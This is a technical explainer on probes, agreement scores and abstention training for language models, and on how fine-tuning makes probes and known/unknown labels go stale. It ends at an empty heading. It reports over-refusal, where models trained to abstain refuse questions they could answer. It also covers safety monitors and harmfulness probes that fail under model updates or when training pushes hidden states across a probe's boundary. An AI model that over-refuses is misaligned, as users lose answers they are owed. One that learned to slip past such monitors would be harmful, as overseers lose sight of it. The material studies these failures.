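# What happens to a language model's internal correctness signals when they become training targets

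## What is an internal correctness signal, and how is it used in training?

A large language model generates an answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and it writes fluently whether or not the answer is right. An *internal correctness signal* is a quantity that a developer computes from the model's hidden states, token probabilities or repeated samples to predict whether its answer is correct. In the simplest use, a program outside the model uses the signal to flag doubtful answers. Developers also use these signals in training, for instance to teach a model to reply "I don't know" where it would otherwise guess. But training changes the hidden states and samples that the signal is computed from, so a signal that predicted errors well before training may predict them badly afterward.

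### Probes, agreement and token-level certainty

Most current language models are transformers, which pass each token through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a *hidden state* for the token, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that the next layer takes as input. The final layer's hidden state determines the probability of each possible next token. Hidden states therefore hold intermediate results of the model's computation, not all of which appear in the generated text.

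A *probe* is a small classifier, usually linear, that a researcher trains to read a property from hidden states. CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023), in *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, used the standard form to find unsupported statements in summaries and dialogue:

p = σ(w·h + b)

Here h is the hidden state at one layer and one token, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a constant, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If w·h + b equals 0, the probe outputs 0.5; if it equals 2, the probe outputs about 0.88. To fit a correctness probe, a researcher has the model answer many questions, grades the answers, stores the hidden states, and adjusts w and b until p is high for correct answers and low for wrong ones, leaving the model itself unchanged. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) used a simpler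 method. It set w to the average hidden state for questions the model answered correctly minus the average for questions it got wrong. As few as 160 examples were enough to produce a robust probe.

*Agreement* is the share of a model's sampled answers to a question that match the most common answer. Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of Australia?" ten times and gives "Canberra" six times and "Sydney" four times. The majority answer is "Canberra" and agreement is 0.6. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses this definition, where answers may match because they have the same words, they have the same meaning, or a second model judges them equivalent. Agreement can be computed without an answer key or access to hidden states, but it doesn't measure whether the majority answer is correct, so ten answers of "Sydney"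 would score 1.0.

Token-level certainty comes from the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens in its answer. If an answer has two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8, the probability of the whole answer is their product, 0.72. Multiplying gives long answers low scores, so researchers often take the geometric mean instead, which is about 0.85 here. These scores have a known weakness, which Mrykhin and Malykh (2026) restate in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*. A low probability may reflect a choice between two wordings of the same fact. A related score, P(True), partly avoids this problem. The developer shows the model a question with a proposed answer, asks whether the answer is correct, and takes the probability of the token "True".

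### Ranking and calibration

Researchers mostly judge a signal by its *AUROC*, the probability that it scores a random correct case above a random incorrect one. For example, if two correct answers score 0.9 and 0.6 and two wrong answers score 0.7 and 0.2, there are four ways to pair a correct answer with a wrong one. The correct answer scores higher in every pair except 0.6 and 0.7, so the AUROC is 3/4, or 0.75. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

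AUROC depends only on how a signal ranks answers, not on the scores themselves. A signal is *calibrated* if its scores match how often the answers are correct, so that about 80 percent of answers scored at 0.8 are right. If ten answers score 0.8 and only five are correct, the signal is overconfident by 0.3. Halving every score would leave the AUROC unchanged but make a calibrated signal underconfident. The difference matters in training because a rule such as "refuse below 0.5" relies on the scores themselves, while "refuse the lowest-scoring third" relies only on their order. The Brier score, a common measure that is sensitive to calibration, is the mean squared gap between score and outcome, so lower is better. A score of 0.8 adds a squared error of 0.04 if the answer is right and 0.64 if it is wrong. *What Am I Missing?* (2026) uses a probe to predict success on mathematics problems and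 reports Brier scores from 0.157 for a model with 1.7 billion parameters down to 0.121 for one with 14 billion.

### How much do hidden states reveal?

Hidden states predict correctness well above chance, even before the model starts writing its answer. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) probed a four-billion-parameter model at the last token of each of 444 programming tasks. The probe predicted whether the model's first attempt would work, with an AUROC of 0.881. Because longer prompts tend to describe harder tasks, Di Cicco also removed the linear effect of prompt length from the hidden states, which lowered the AUROC only to 0.842. The signal usually gets stronger after the model has written its answer. In *HARISSA* (2026), a system for running small models on local devices, the AUROC on medical exam questions was 0.63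 before the answer and 0.83 after it.

Probes transfer less reliably to new material. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues fitted probes on trivia questions, and these also predicted success on questions about cities, birth years and Olympic medals, better than the models' stated confidence did. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the probes stayed near chance regardless of how many trivia examples they were fitted on. Mrykhin and Malykh fitted linear probes on two of three datasets, tested them on the third, and got AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.57. A weak linear probe is poor evidence that the hidden states contain no information about correctness, because the information may be present in a form the probe misses. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports that, for a model set to reason at length, a linear probe on hidden states from before the model began to write reached only 0.64,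 while a small neural network reached 0.76.

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) claims that models encode more factual knowledge than their outputs show. The study sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 factual questions from three models with seven to nine billion parameters. For each question, it measured how often each scoring method ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one. A linear probe on hidden states beat the best output-based score by a relative 40 percent on average, ranging from 14 percent for a Llama model to 57 percent for a Gemma model. In 9 percent of the questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong candidate although the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. One such question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. The Gemma model gave a probability of 0.76 to "BMW", which makes an engine also called the B58, but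 the probe ranked "Volvo Buses" first.

That result overstates the probe's advantage, because the probe had learned from graded examples and the output-based scores had not. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) corrected for this by training a combined detector on the answer text, its form, the prompt, the token scores and the agreement among samples, then adding hidden states. Adding them raised the AUROC by about 0.004 on a task of recalling cybersecurity identifiers and by about 0.039 on multiple-choice questions. The first task left little room for improvement, since the identifier alone predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.98 for one model, but limited room is a weaker explanation for the second result. Hidden states seem to duplicate much of what a careful observer could learn from outside the model.

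*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studied models that run the same layers repeatedly. Early in the reasoning, hidden states added little to question difficulty as a predictor of correctness across different questions, but they still separated correct from incorrect answers to the same question. Gekhman and colleagues also measured how well answers to the same question were ranked. Abstention, however, is largely a matter of choosing which questions to answer, so much of a probe's success at it may come from recognizing hard questions.

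### Abstention training on one question

In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) introduced the basic method for teaching a model to abstain. They had a model answer each training question once, then labeled the question certain if the answer matched the reference and uncertain if it didn't. In their main version, the model then learned to give the reference answer followed by "I am sure" for certain questions and "I am unsure" for uncertain ones. In a variant, it learned to refuse the uncertain questions instead. In *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024) sampled ten answers per question instead of one and sorted the questions by whether the share of correct answers reached a threshold.

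A developer asks the model for the capital of Australia ten times. A program checks each reply against the reference answer and finds that six say "Canberra", so the share correct is 0.6. At a threshold of 0.5, the question counts as known, and the training target is one of the model's own correct replies. At a threshold of 1.0, which Cheng and colleagues used by default, the same question counts as unknown, and the target is "I don't know". The developer repeats this for thousands of questions and fine-tunes the model on the resulting pairs. Two almost identical questions can fall on opposite sides of the threshold and so receive opposite targets.

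Calculating the share of a model's answers that are correct requires an answer key. Without one, agreement among the answers can be used instead. In another variant, Zhang and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question, measured how much they varied, and marked the half of the questions with the most variation as uncertain. A probe's score can also replace the answer key.

Abstention training can improve a model's decisions about when to answer, but it also makes the model refuse questions it could have answered correctly, which is called *over-refusal*. When Cheng and colleagues trained a Llama 2 chat model with seven billion parameters on its own labels, it answered correctly or refused appropriately on 74.75 percent of test questions, against 66.93 percent with a prompt that merely permitted refusal. But it also refused some questions labeled as known, and these refusals accounted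 for 19.24 percent of all questions. Accuracy on the answered questions can also overstate the benefit of training. The refusal variant of R-Tuning, applied to a model with 13 billion parameters, answered 44 percent of one factual test set and got 87 percent of those answers right. Without this training, the model already got 79 percent right on the same questions, against 42 percent on the whole set, so most of the apparent gain came from the selection of questions.

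### Three routes from signal to training

The pipeline above is the most indirect way to train on a signal. The developer measures the signal, uses it only to choose or label examples, and then trains the model on ordinary text. No part of the update rewards the model for a higher probe score or for more agreement. Both may still shift as a side effect, because training can change every weight that affects the hidden states.

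A developer can instead use the signal as a reward. In reinforcement learning, the model samples an answer, a scoring function scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score may be a probe's output or a measure of how well the answer agrees with other samples. Training favors whatever raises the score, so if assertive wording raises the probe's output as much as a correct fact does, training reinforces assertive wording too. Training still raises the score by trial and error, since only behavior that appears in the model's samples can earn a reward.

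Developers usually restrain this process with a *KL penalty*, a training term that keeps the model's output distribution close to that of a reference model, most often the model before reinforcement learning. A common form is

reward = score − β · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

where π(y|x) is the probability that the current model gives to answer y on question x, π_ref is the same for the reference model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the current model's samples, the logarithm equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far two distributions differ. If training raises an answer's probability from 0.1 to 0.4, the logarithm is about 1.39, and with β at 0.1 the answer loses 0.14 of its reward. The penalty compares outputs only. It does not directly hold the hidden states in place, so a probe's input can move while the text stays much the same.

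The third route puts the probe inside the loss, the quantity that training minimizes:

L = L_text + λ · L_probe

L_text is the ordinary text-prediction loss and λ weights the probe's part. If L_probe is the usual cross-entropy between the probe's output p and a target y of 0 or 1, its gradient with respect to the hidden state is (p − y)·w. Suppose the target is 1 and the probe outputs 0.3. The gradient is −0.7·w, so a training step pushes the hidden state along w, which raises p. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes these gradients, also computes them for the weights in every earlier layer. Training doesn't depend on the model happening to produce a rewarded answer, because the gradient gives the effect of each weight on the signal. This route changes the signal most directly of the three.

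The effect of this training depends heavily on the target. *HARISSA* describes fine-tuning a model to predict whether its answers are correct from the hidden state after the answer. The targets are 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, so training separates the two groups. The probe improved and the answers barely changed. If a developer instead sets the target to 1 for every answer, hoping to make the model more accurate, the gradient carries no information about which answers are true. Training could then lower the loss either by teaching the model the right fact or by moving the hidden state of a wrong answer along w.

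### Labels about answers and labels about models

Fitting a probe and training a model to abstain both require labels, though a reward for agreement does not. There are two kinds of label. An *answer-level label* marks whether a given answer is true. The label for "Canberra is the capital of Australia" is "true" for every model at every stage of training. A *model-level label* marks whether a particular model can answer a question, and it applies only to that model. The model that said "Canberra" six times in ten gets the label "unknown" at a threshold of 1.0. If it says "Canberra" ten times in ten after further training, that label is wrong. Training can also turn a known question into an unknown one.

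Cheng and colleagues trained the same Llama model on model-level labels made with two other models, Mistral and Baichuan, instead of Llama itself. The share of correct answers and appropriate refusals fell from 74.75 percent to 69.00 and 61.92 percent, respectively, and over-refusal rose from 19.24 to 27.68 and 36.37 percent of all questions. Part of the damage came from the larger number of refusals in the borrowed data. A model's own labels can also become wrong as training changes it, but they should cause less harm, because a model partway through training differs from its starting point far less than Llama differs from Baichuan. Outdated labels can affect evaluation too. The test labels in this experiment described Llama before training, so a question whose answer it had since forgotten would still count as known.

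A probe can go out of date whichever kind of label it was trained on. Its weights w fit the hidden states of one version of the model, and if training changes those states, w may no longer point from wrong answers to right ones. With answer-level labels, the developer can fix this fairly easily by running the same texts through the changed model and refitting the probe to the new hidden states and the old labels. With model-level labels, the developer must first sample and grade new answers from the changed model, because a probe refitted to the old labels would learn what an earlier version of the model could do.

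## How does fine-tuning change the representations a probe reads?

A *frozen probe* keeps the weights fitted before fine-tuning, while a *fresh probe* is fitted from scratch on the fine-tuned model's hidden states. Fine-tuning can affect a frozen probe in four ways. It can shift all the hidden states by the same amount, rotate the direction that separates correct from incorrect answers, rescale the states, or shrink the difference between the states for correct and incorrect answers. Only the last destroys information. After the other three, the information is still in the hidden states, but the frozen probe's output is no longer reliable.

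### Shift, scale, rotation and loss

Suppose x is an answer's position along the probe's direction w. It is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of −1 for wrong answers and +1 for correct ones. If correct and wrong answers are equally common, the log-odds that an answer is correct are 2x, so a well-fitted probe outputs σ(2x). An answer at x = 1 scores 0.88. The developer lets the model answer when x is above 0 and has it refuse otherwise. The table shows how each change affects this example.

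| Change to the hidden states | AUROC, frozen probe | AUROC, fresh probe | Correct answers above threshold | Wrong answers above threshold | Actual accuracy of answers scored 0.88 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.92 | 0.92 | 84% | 16% | 88% |
| Shift by 4 against w | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.1% | 0% | over 99.9% |
| Scale doubled around 0 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 84% | 16% | 73% |
| Rotation by 60° | 0.76 | 0.92 | 69% | 31% | 73% |
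| Loss of half the gap | 0.76 | 0.76 | 69% | 31% | 73% |

A shift adds the same vector δ to every hidden state, so every score changes by the same amount, w·δ. The order of the answers and the AUROC stay the same. But the shift in the table puts almost every answer below the threshold, so the model would refuse nearly everything. Correcting the constant b fixes this without a new w. A shift at right angles to w has no effect on the probe.

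A change of scale also preserves the order. Doubling the scale doubles the probe's log-odds, which makes it overconfident, and dividing its scores by two corrects this. A threshold at the midpoint still works, but one far into the tail may not. If 1 percent of wrong answers score above a threshold, it lies 2.33 standard deviations above their mean score. If the spread of their scores then grows by half, the threshold lies only 1.55 standard deviations above the mean, and 6 percent of wrong answers score above it.

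Rotation does affect the ranking. Take two Gaussian classes with identity covariance, which means that each has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction and no correlation between directions. Their means are a distance d apart. Before training, w has length 1 and points from one mean to the other. Training then turns the line between the means by an angle θ, so only d·cos θ of the gap lies along w, while the standard deviation along w is still 1. For a random correct answer and a random wrong one, the difference in score has a mean of d·cos θ and a variance of 1 + 1 = 2. The AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive:

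AUROC = Φ(d · cos θ / √2)

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With d = 2, the AUROC is 0.92 at 0°, 0.89 at 30°, 0.76 at 60° and 0.50 at 90°. Small rotations lower the AUROC only slightly because the cosine changes slowly near zero. Beyond 90° the AUROC falls below chance, and the probe tends to score wrong answers higher than correct ones. Training a new probe after the rotation fully restores the original AUROC, because the means are still d apart.

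Halving the gap between the classes has the same effect on the frozen probe as rotating the representations by 60°. Only the fresh probe distinguishes the two changes, because its performance recovers after a rotation but not when the gap shrinks.

### Thresholds can fail while rankings hold

Real updates combine these changes, and the threshold often fails first. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, studied probes that flag harmful requests. They set each threshold so that about 1 percent of harmless requests exceeded it, then replaced the model with a later version without changing the probe or threshold. Replacing the base version of Mistral-7B with the version trained to follow instructions raised the share of harmless requests flagged from 1.01 to 15.12 percent, while the AUROC fell by only 0.0058. Another Mistral update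 had the opposite effect, reducing the share of harmful requests caught from 73.8 to 36.5 percent. The AUROC again barely moved, from 0.978 to 0.973, so a developer who monitored only the AUROC would have missed both failures.

To test whether shift and scale explained the failures, Shire and Kim shifted and rescaled the old scores of harmless requests to match the mean and standard deviation of the new ones, then counted how many crossed the threshold. Across 63 combinations of update and layer, this reproduced the change in the false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in about 90 percent of cases. Many of those cases were easy to reproduce because the rate had hardly changed. Among the 22 cases where it had changed substantially, the method succeeded in 17, but using the shift alone succeeded in only 9, so scale mattered too. Shire and Kim also tested a repair in nine cases. Resetting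 the threshold on stored harmless requests brought the false-positive rate back to within 2 percent of its target on average, with no new labels.

The probe's false-positive rate depended heavily on the subject of the training data. Shire and Kim fine-tuned the Mistral base model for 25 steps on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, and the false-positive rate at the worst-affected layer was 1.6 times its target. After 25 steps on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, it was 21 times its target. Both runs moved the average hidden state a long way, but almost at right angles to w. At the layer where the probe worked best, multiplying the length of the movement by its cosine with w gives a shift along w of about 0.04 for the general data and 2.1 for the safety data. These results for harmfulness probes suggest, but don't show, that abstention training would also affect a correctness probe more than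 general fine-tuning does, because abstention targets depend on whether the model was right.

Shire and Kim summarize a concurrent study that offers the most direct parallel for correctness. It used probes to predict the errors of a model that reads both images and text. Further training mostly shifted the probes' scores without changing their ranking, so the calibration drifted. If text-only models behave the same way, a rule such as "refuse the lowest-scoring third" should keep working longer than "refuse below 0.5".

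Shire and Kim also found smaller changes late in training. In four steps that each began from a fine-tuned model, the false-positive rate changed by at most 22 percent. Most of the larger changes came when a base model became an assistant, but many of those comparisons also used a different input format, so the kind of update may not be the cause.

### What survives ordinary fine-tuning

*Post-training* is the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that turn a base model, trained only to predict text, into an assistant. It seems to largely preserve the model's internal distinction between true and false statements. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with a version fine-tuned on example conversations and with the finished assistant. Like Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, they made each probe from a difference of average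 hidden states. They fitted it on five sets of true and false statements and tested it on a sixth. On the assistant's hidden states, the base model's probe was between 2.3 points less accurate and 3.8 points more accurate than the assistant's own probe.

The direction for refusing harmful requests changed much more. When Du and colleagues removed the assistant's own refusal direction from its hidden states, its refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 98 to 1 percent. Removing the base model's direction instead lowered the rate only to 95 percent. Post-training deliberately teaches refusal, which may explain the difference. Abstention training teaches a form of refusal that depends on correctness, so the truthfulness result may not carry over to it. That result also rests on answer-level labels, so it doesn't show whether a probe for what the model itself can answer would still work after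 post-training.

*Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* (2025) found that fine-tuning on HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset, made a model more likely to invent answers to questions beyond its knowledge. Yet new probes trained on the fine-tuned model still separated the questions it could answer from those it couldn't, with a high AUROC at every layer. So fine-tuning had mainly damaged the model's expression of uncertainty, not its internal information about what it knew. A probe trained before fine-tuning and left unchanged might still have failed, because the direction encoding that information may have rotated.

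Truthfulness information also stays in largely the same parts of the model. Each layer of a transformer contains several *attention heads*, components that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. Choi, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Truth Stays in the Family*, fitted a separate probe to each head's output and scored the head by how accurately its probe told truthful answers from hallucinated ones. They then compared the scores of language models with those of descendants trained to handle images and other inputs. Within a family, the scores correlated at about 0.77 to 0.98. When Choi and colleagues used different datasets for the parent and its descendants, the correlations in one family fell to between 0.51 and 0.64. Correlations with an unrelated model were only 0.04 to 0.08.

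Choi and colleagues attribute this inheritance to small weight changes. Their stronger evidence is that attention weights changed little overall within a family. They also found that fine-tuning changed the early layers most, while 16 of the 20 highest-scoring heads in one descendant were in layers 10 to 31. This is weaker evidence because those are 22 of the model's 32 layers, so an even spread would put about 14 of the 20 heads there. The study provides only indirect evidence about frozen correctness probes, since it tested whether answers agreed with a supplied text or image, not whether the model could recall facts unaided. Each model also had its own probes, so the correlations show that the same heads remain informative, but not that the same w still works.

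In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) fitted probes on four base models to detect harmful requests rather than correctness. He then applied them unchanged to each model's instruction-tuned version and to a version fine-tuned on reasoning written by a stronger model. The direction from safe to unsafe prompts rotated by 17° to 35°, but the probes' AUROC, which started at 0.88 to 0.93, changed by between −0.011 and +0.027. The study used only 450 prompts, and the uncertainty intervals for some models extended to AUROC losses of 0.03 to 0.05.

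The rotation formula explains part of this stability, since even a 35° rotation leaves 82 percent of the gap along w. On the models trained on reasoning, the probes kept 88 to 98 percent of the separation that fresh probes achieved, more than the 82 to 86 percent predicted from the angles. Hidden states don't have identity covariance, so part of the rotation can be in directions that barely affect the probe's scores. Fresh probes also separated the classes slightly better after training than before, which offset some of the loss. Because the angle is a poor guide to whether a probe still works, Tsatsos recommends measuring the probe's performance directly.

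### When the ranking breaks too

Some fine-tuning lowers a frozen probe's AUROC. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), standard safety probes lost roughly 8 to 10 points of AUROC after researchers fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter model to refuse harmful requests. Storing the model's weights at lower precision caused no comparable drop, so the loss came from what the model learned during fine-tuning.

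*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) found that probes refitted after fine-tuning recovered most of the lost performance. Shire and Kim report a median recovery of 98 percent of the lost AUROC. This suggests that this kind of damage comes mostly from rotation of the representations. The damage again depended on what the training was about, and fine-tuning aimed at privacy did the most harm to probes for private information.

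Refitting a probe doesn't always fully restore its performance. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tracked probes while a model was trained with reinforcement learning on coding tasks. The probes read information supplied in the prompt, not correctness. A frozen probe fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while a probe refitted at each checkpoint fell to 0.792, so refitting recovered about half of the decline. The model could have lost the rest of the information or started encoding it less linearly, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two. For developers who train on correctness signals, this suggests that even a fresh probe can get worse, including when the reward doesn't target it.

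### Does one direction carry the correctness signal?

A probe might be especially fragile if the whole signal lay along a single direction. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) reports something close to this. The "mean shift" is the gap between the average hidden states of factual and hallucinated answers, not a movement of all the hidden states during training. The experiments used a controlled *paired-example* setting, in which the models read factual and hallucinated answers from existing datasets instead of writing their own.

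Across three datasets and three models with seven to eight billion parameters, position along this single direction predicted hallucination with an average AUROC of 0.834. A logistic probe on the full hidden state reached 0.952. When Lee and colleagues removed the direction from the hidden states, detection fell to 0.499, about chance. The means were about 1.5 standard deviations apart along the direction. For that separation, the formula above gives 0.86 at 0°, close to the measured 0.834.

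The fall to chance is mostly a mathematical consequence of the test, so it is weak evidence of fragility. *LEACE* (2023) proves that if two classes have the same average hidden state, no linear classifier can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant guess, for any convex loss, including the cross-entropy used to fit logistic probes. Removing the direction between the averages makes them equal, so almost any property that a linear probe can read would fail this test, however robustly the model encodes it. The theorem doesn't guarantee an AUROC of 0.5, because AUROC measures ranking instead of loss, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes. Two classes with equal means but differently skewed distributions can still be partly separable.

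A signal along one direction can also be spread redundantly across many coordinates. Suppose that 100 independent coordinates of the hidden state each differ by 0.2 standard deviations between correct and wrong answers. Together they give a separation of d = 0.2 · √100 = 2. Erasing any ten of them lowers d only to 1.90 and the AUROC from 0.92 to 0.91, but erasing the mean-difference direction, which combines all 100, removes the separation entirely. Lee and colleagues' models resemble this example. A probe on 100 randomly chosen coordinates, out of roughly 4,000, still reached an AUROC of 0.840.

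Lee and colleagues didn't follow a frozen probe through fine-tuning, so any implication for training is an inference. Ordinary fine-tuning seems unlikely to erase one particular direction by accident, and the rotations that Tsatsos measured would weaken a signal along it only slightly. Training against a probe is riskier because the probe's gradient points along its weight vector, w. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), for instance, a frozen harmfulness probe failed when training moved the hidden states across its boundary.

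A more immediate weakness is that the direction depends on the data. Lee and colleagues found an average cosine of only about 0.12 between directions from different datasets, against 0.85 between directions from two halves of the same dataset with different question categories. In a small pilot on 817 examples, they also applied the direction from the paired examples to answers that a model had generated itself. The AUROC was 0.477, and the cosine between this direction and the one from the generated answers was −0.095, or about 95°. No fine-tuning took place between the two measurements. A developer who fits a probe on prewritten answers should therefore test it on the model's own answers before training begins. Otherwise, an existing mismatch could look like damage from training.

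## Why do labels of known and unknown questions go out of date?

A *stale label* is a model-level label that was right for the starting model but is wrong for the model now being trained. Other labels look stale but were wrong from the start because of a measurement error.

### Static and dynamic conflict

*Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) attributes over-refusal to two kinds of conflict in the training data. One of these, *dynamic conflict*, arises when fine-tuning makes the model able to answer a question whose target is still "I don't know". Suppose a model names Canberra as Australia's capital in four of ten attempts, and a question is labeled unknown if the model is correct in fewer than half of its attempts. If the model improves to eight of ten partway through training, every further pass over the data still trains it to refuse.

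*Static conflict* arises when two questions have similar hidden states but opposite targets, even if the model doesn't change. For example, the question about Australia's capital might count as unknown and the one about New Zealand's as known. Training the model to refuse the first question then also makes it more likely to refuse the second. To measure this, Zhu and colleagues compared each unknown question with the known question whose final-layer hidden state was most similar, and counted a conflict if the cosine similarity exceeded a threshold such as 0.97.

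They found fewer conflicts when they also selected questions by the model's certainty. They explain this by saying that certainty changes smoothly with the hidden state, whereas correctness can jump. But the probability of any given answer changes smoothly too. A simpler explanation is that two similar hidden states can both lead to the answer "B" with the same certainty, even though "B" is right for one question and wrong for the other.

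A follow-up from an overlapping team, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *GRAIT*, describes how refusals spread from one question to another. A training step on one refusal example changes the loss for refusing a second question by about

−η · ⟨g₁, g₂⟩

where η is the learning rate and g₁ and g₂ are the gradients of the loss for replying "I don't know" to each question. If the gradients point in similar directions, the step makes both refusals more likely. On multiple-choice questions, an example's influence on unknown questions correlated at 0.886 with its influence on known ones. The examples that taught refusal best therefore also tended to cause the most over-refusal. The study concludes that developers can reduce over-refusal but not eliminate it. Fresh labels wouldn't remove this kind of spread.

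Cheng and colleagues trained a Llama 2 model to answer "I don't know" to every question it had not answered correctly in all ten samples. Part of the resulting fall in correct answers was therefore intended, since even a question the model answered correctly nine times in ten received that target. Zhu and colleagues use these results to illustrate the harm of over-refusal. They report that the training lowered accuracy from 45.05 to 28.57 percent on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and from 24.65 to 15.93 percent on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. The starting figures are actually the shares of questions that the model answered correctly in all ten samples before this training. The fall in accuracy may be larger than reported, because Zhu and colleagues measured the same model's accuracy on TriviaQA at 54.0 percent.

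### Forecasting the change with rehearsal

Before the main training starts, Zhu and colleagues' method, CRaFT, tries to identify labels that will go out of date. The developer first measures the starting model's correctness and certainty on every question. For MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, correctness is the probability the model gives the right letter. Certainty is the negative entropy of the four letter probabilities, which is highest when one letter has all the probability. For TriviaQA, the developer samples ten answers to each question. Correctness is the share that match the reference answer, and certainty is the average similarity of the answers' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent their meaning.

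The next step is *rehearsal training*. The developer fine-tunes a copy of the model on about 1,000 questions that it already answers almost perfectly. These questions teach the copy few new facts, so Zhu and colleagues expect any change to resemble what fine-tuning does to the model's existing knowledge. The developer then measures the copy on the full dataset and calculates the change in correctness:

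Δμ = μ_after − μ_before

If a question started below the correctness threshold and its score rose, the developer leaves it out of the training data. The remaining low-scoring questions are candidates for refusal. The developer selects those with the lowest certainty, along with the known questions with the highest certainty, using four refusals for every answer. The developer then trains the original model on this selection and no longer needs the copy.

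CRaFT selects refusal examples by certainty, favoring questions on which the model's answers vary, so it may leave the model's most consistent errors without a refusal target. If a model gives the wrong answer "Sydney" ten times out of ten, its correctness is 0 and its certainty is at the maximum, so the question ranks last among the candidates for refusal. *GRAIT* selects refusal examples by their gradients instead, and *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) filters them with a probe.

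Rehearsal also predicts the effects of training that differs from the main run, because the copy learns only from correct answers, while four-fifths of the main run's examples are refusals. It updates the labels only once, before training begins, so it can't correct labels that go out of date later in the run.

### How many labels actually change?

Zhu and colleagues counted the changes in an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. On MMLU, 5,175 of 14,042 questions started with a correctness below 0.5. After rehearsal on 1,000 questions, 3,571 of those 5,175 (69 percent) had improved. With other amounts of rehearsal, between 63 and 69 percent improved. On TriviaQA, 42,457 questions started below 0.5, and about 12 percent of them improved after rehearsal on 200, 1,000 or 3,000 questions. After rehearsal on 8,000 questions, 22.5 percent improved.

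These counts include every increase, however small. If the probability of the right letter rises from 0.02 to 0.05, the question counts as improved, but the model still almost always gets it wrong and "unknown" is still the right label. Only questions that cross the threshold have stale labels, and the published counts don't show how many did.

The MMLU result could partly reflect a general loss of confidence. If rehearsal moved all the letter probabilities toward 0.25, low scores would rise and high scores would fall without any gain in knowledge. Consistent with this, only 13 percent of the questions that started at 0.5 or above improved (1,169 of 8,867), although 1,629 of the 8,867 already scored above 0.99 and had almost no room to rise.

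On TriviaQA, sampling adds another problem, *regression to the mean*. Suppose the model has a 0.5 chance of answering a question correctly, and that chance stays the same. Ten samples contain four or fewer correct answers 38 percent of the time, and a threshold of 0.5 then labels the question unknown. If the developer samples ten new answers to such questions, the score rises in 73 percent of cases and reaches at least 0.5 in 62 percent, so most of these labels would look out of date even though the model hasn't changed. This noise may explain why the share of questions that improved barely changed between 200 and 3,000 rehearsal questions, but the model adapting quickly to the question format would also explain it. Measuring the starting model twice, with no training in between, would show how much of the apparent improvement is noise.

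A stricter measurement suggests that few truly unknown questions become answerable. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested Google's PaLM 2-S model with ten different prompts per question. For each prompt they took the model's most likely answer and 16 random samples, which gave 170 answers per question. They counted a question as unknown only if every answer was wrong. They then fine-tuned the model on several datasets and tested it on questions outside the training data. It answered at most 3.2 percent of the unknown test questions correctly. On questions where its most likely answer had been right for some prompts and wrong for others, it got 37 to 70 percent right, depending on the training.

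Labels should therefore go out of date mainly for borderline questions, and a high threshold labels more of these as unknown. When Gekhman and colleagues used fewer than ten prompts to label the questions, the fine-tuned model correctly answered more of those labeled unknown. So some of the labels were wrong from the start, and more careful measurement would have corrected them without any need to predict how training would change the model. The experiment doesn't test one part of dynamic conflict, because it doesn't track individual questions while the model is trained to refuse them.

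### A problem with the published rule

The published description of CRaFT is inconsistent about questions that the model never answers correctly. The algorithm keeps a low-scoring question as a candidate for refusal only if Δμ, the change in its score after rehearsal, is below 0. A question with no correct answers in ten starts with a score of 0, which can't fall, so the rule always excludes it. On TriviaQA, this would leave only questions that the model answered correctly at least once before rehearsal and less often afterward. The model would then be trained to refuse questions it can sometimes answer, but not the ones it never answered correctly before rehearsal.

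A figure caption in the same paper gives a different rule, which excludes a question only if Δμ is above 0. That version keeps questions that stay at 0 and fits the purpose of the method better. The paper doesn't establish which version produced its results.

The MMLU numbers are inconsistent under either version. The training set has 5,000 questions, so a ratio of four refusals to one answer requires 4,000 refusals. But if 3,571 of the 5,175 low-scoring questions improved, at most 1,604 remain as candidates for refusal. A threshold above 0.5 or repeated examples would supply more, but neither appears in the description. This discrepancy makes it harder to attribute CRaFT's results to removing the improving questions.

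### Does CRaFT reduce over-refusal?

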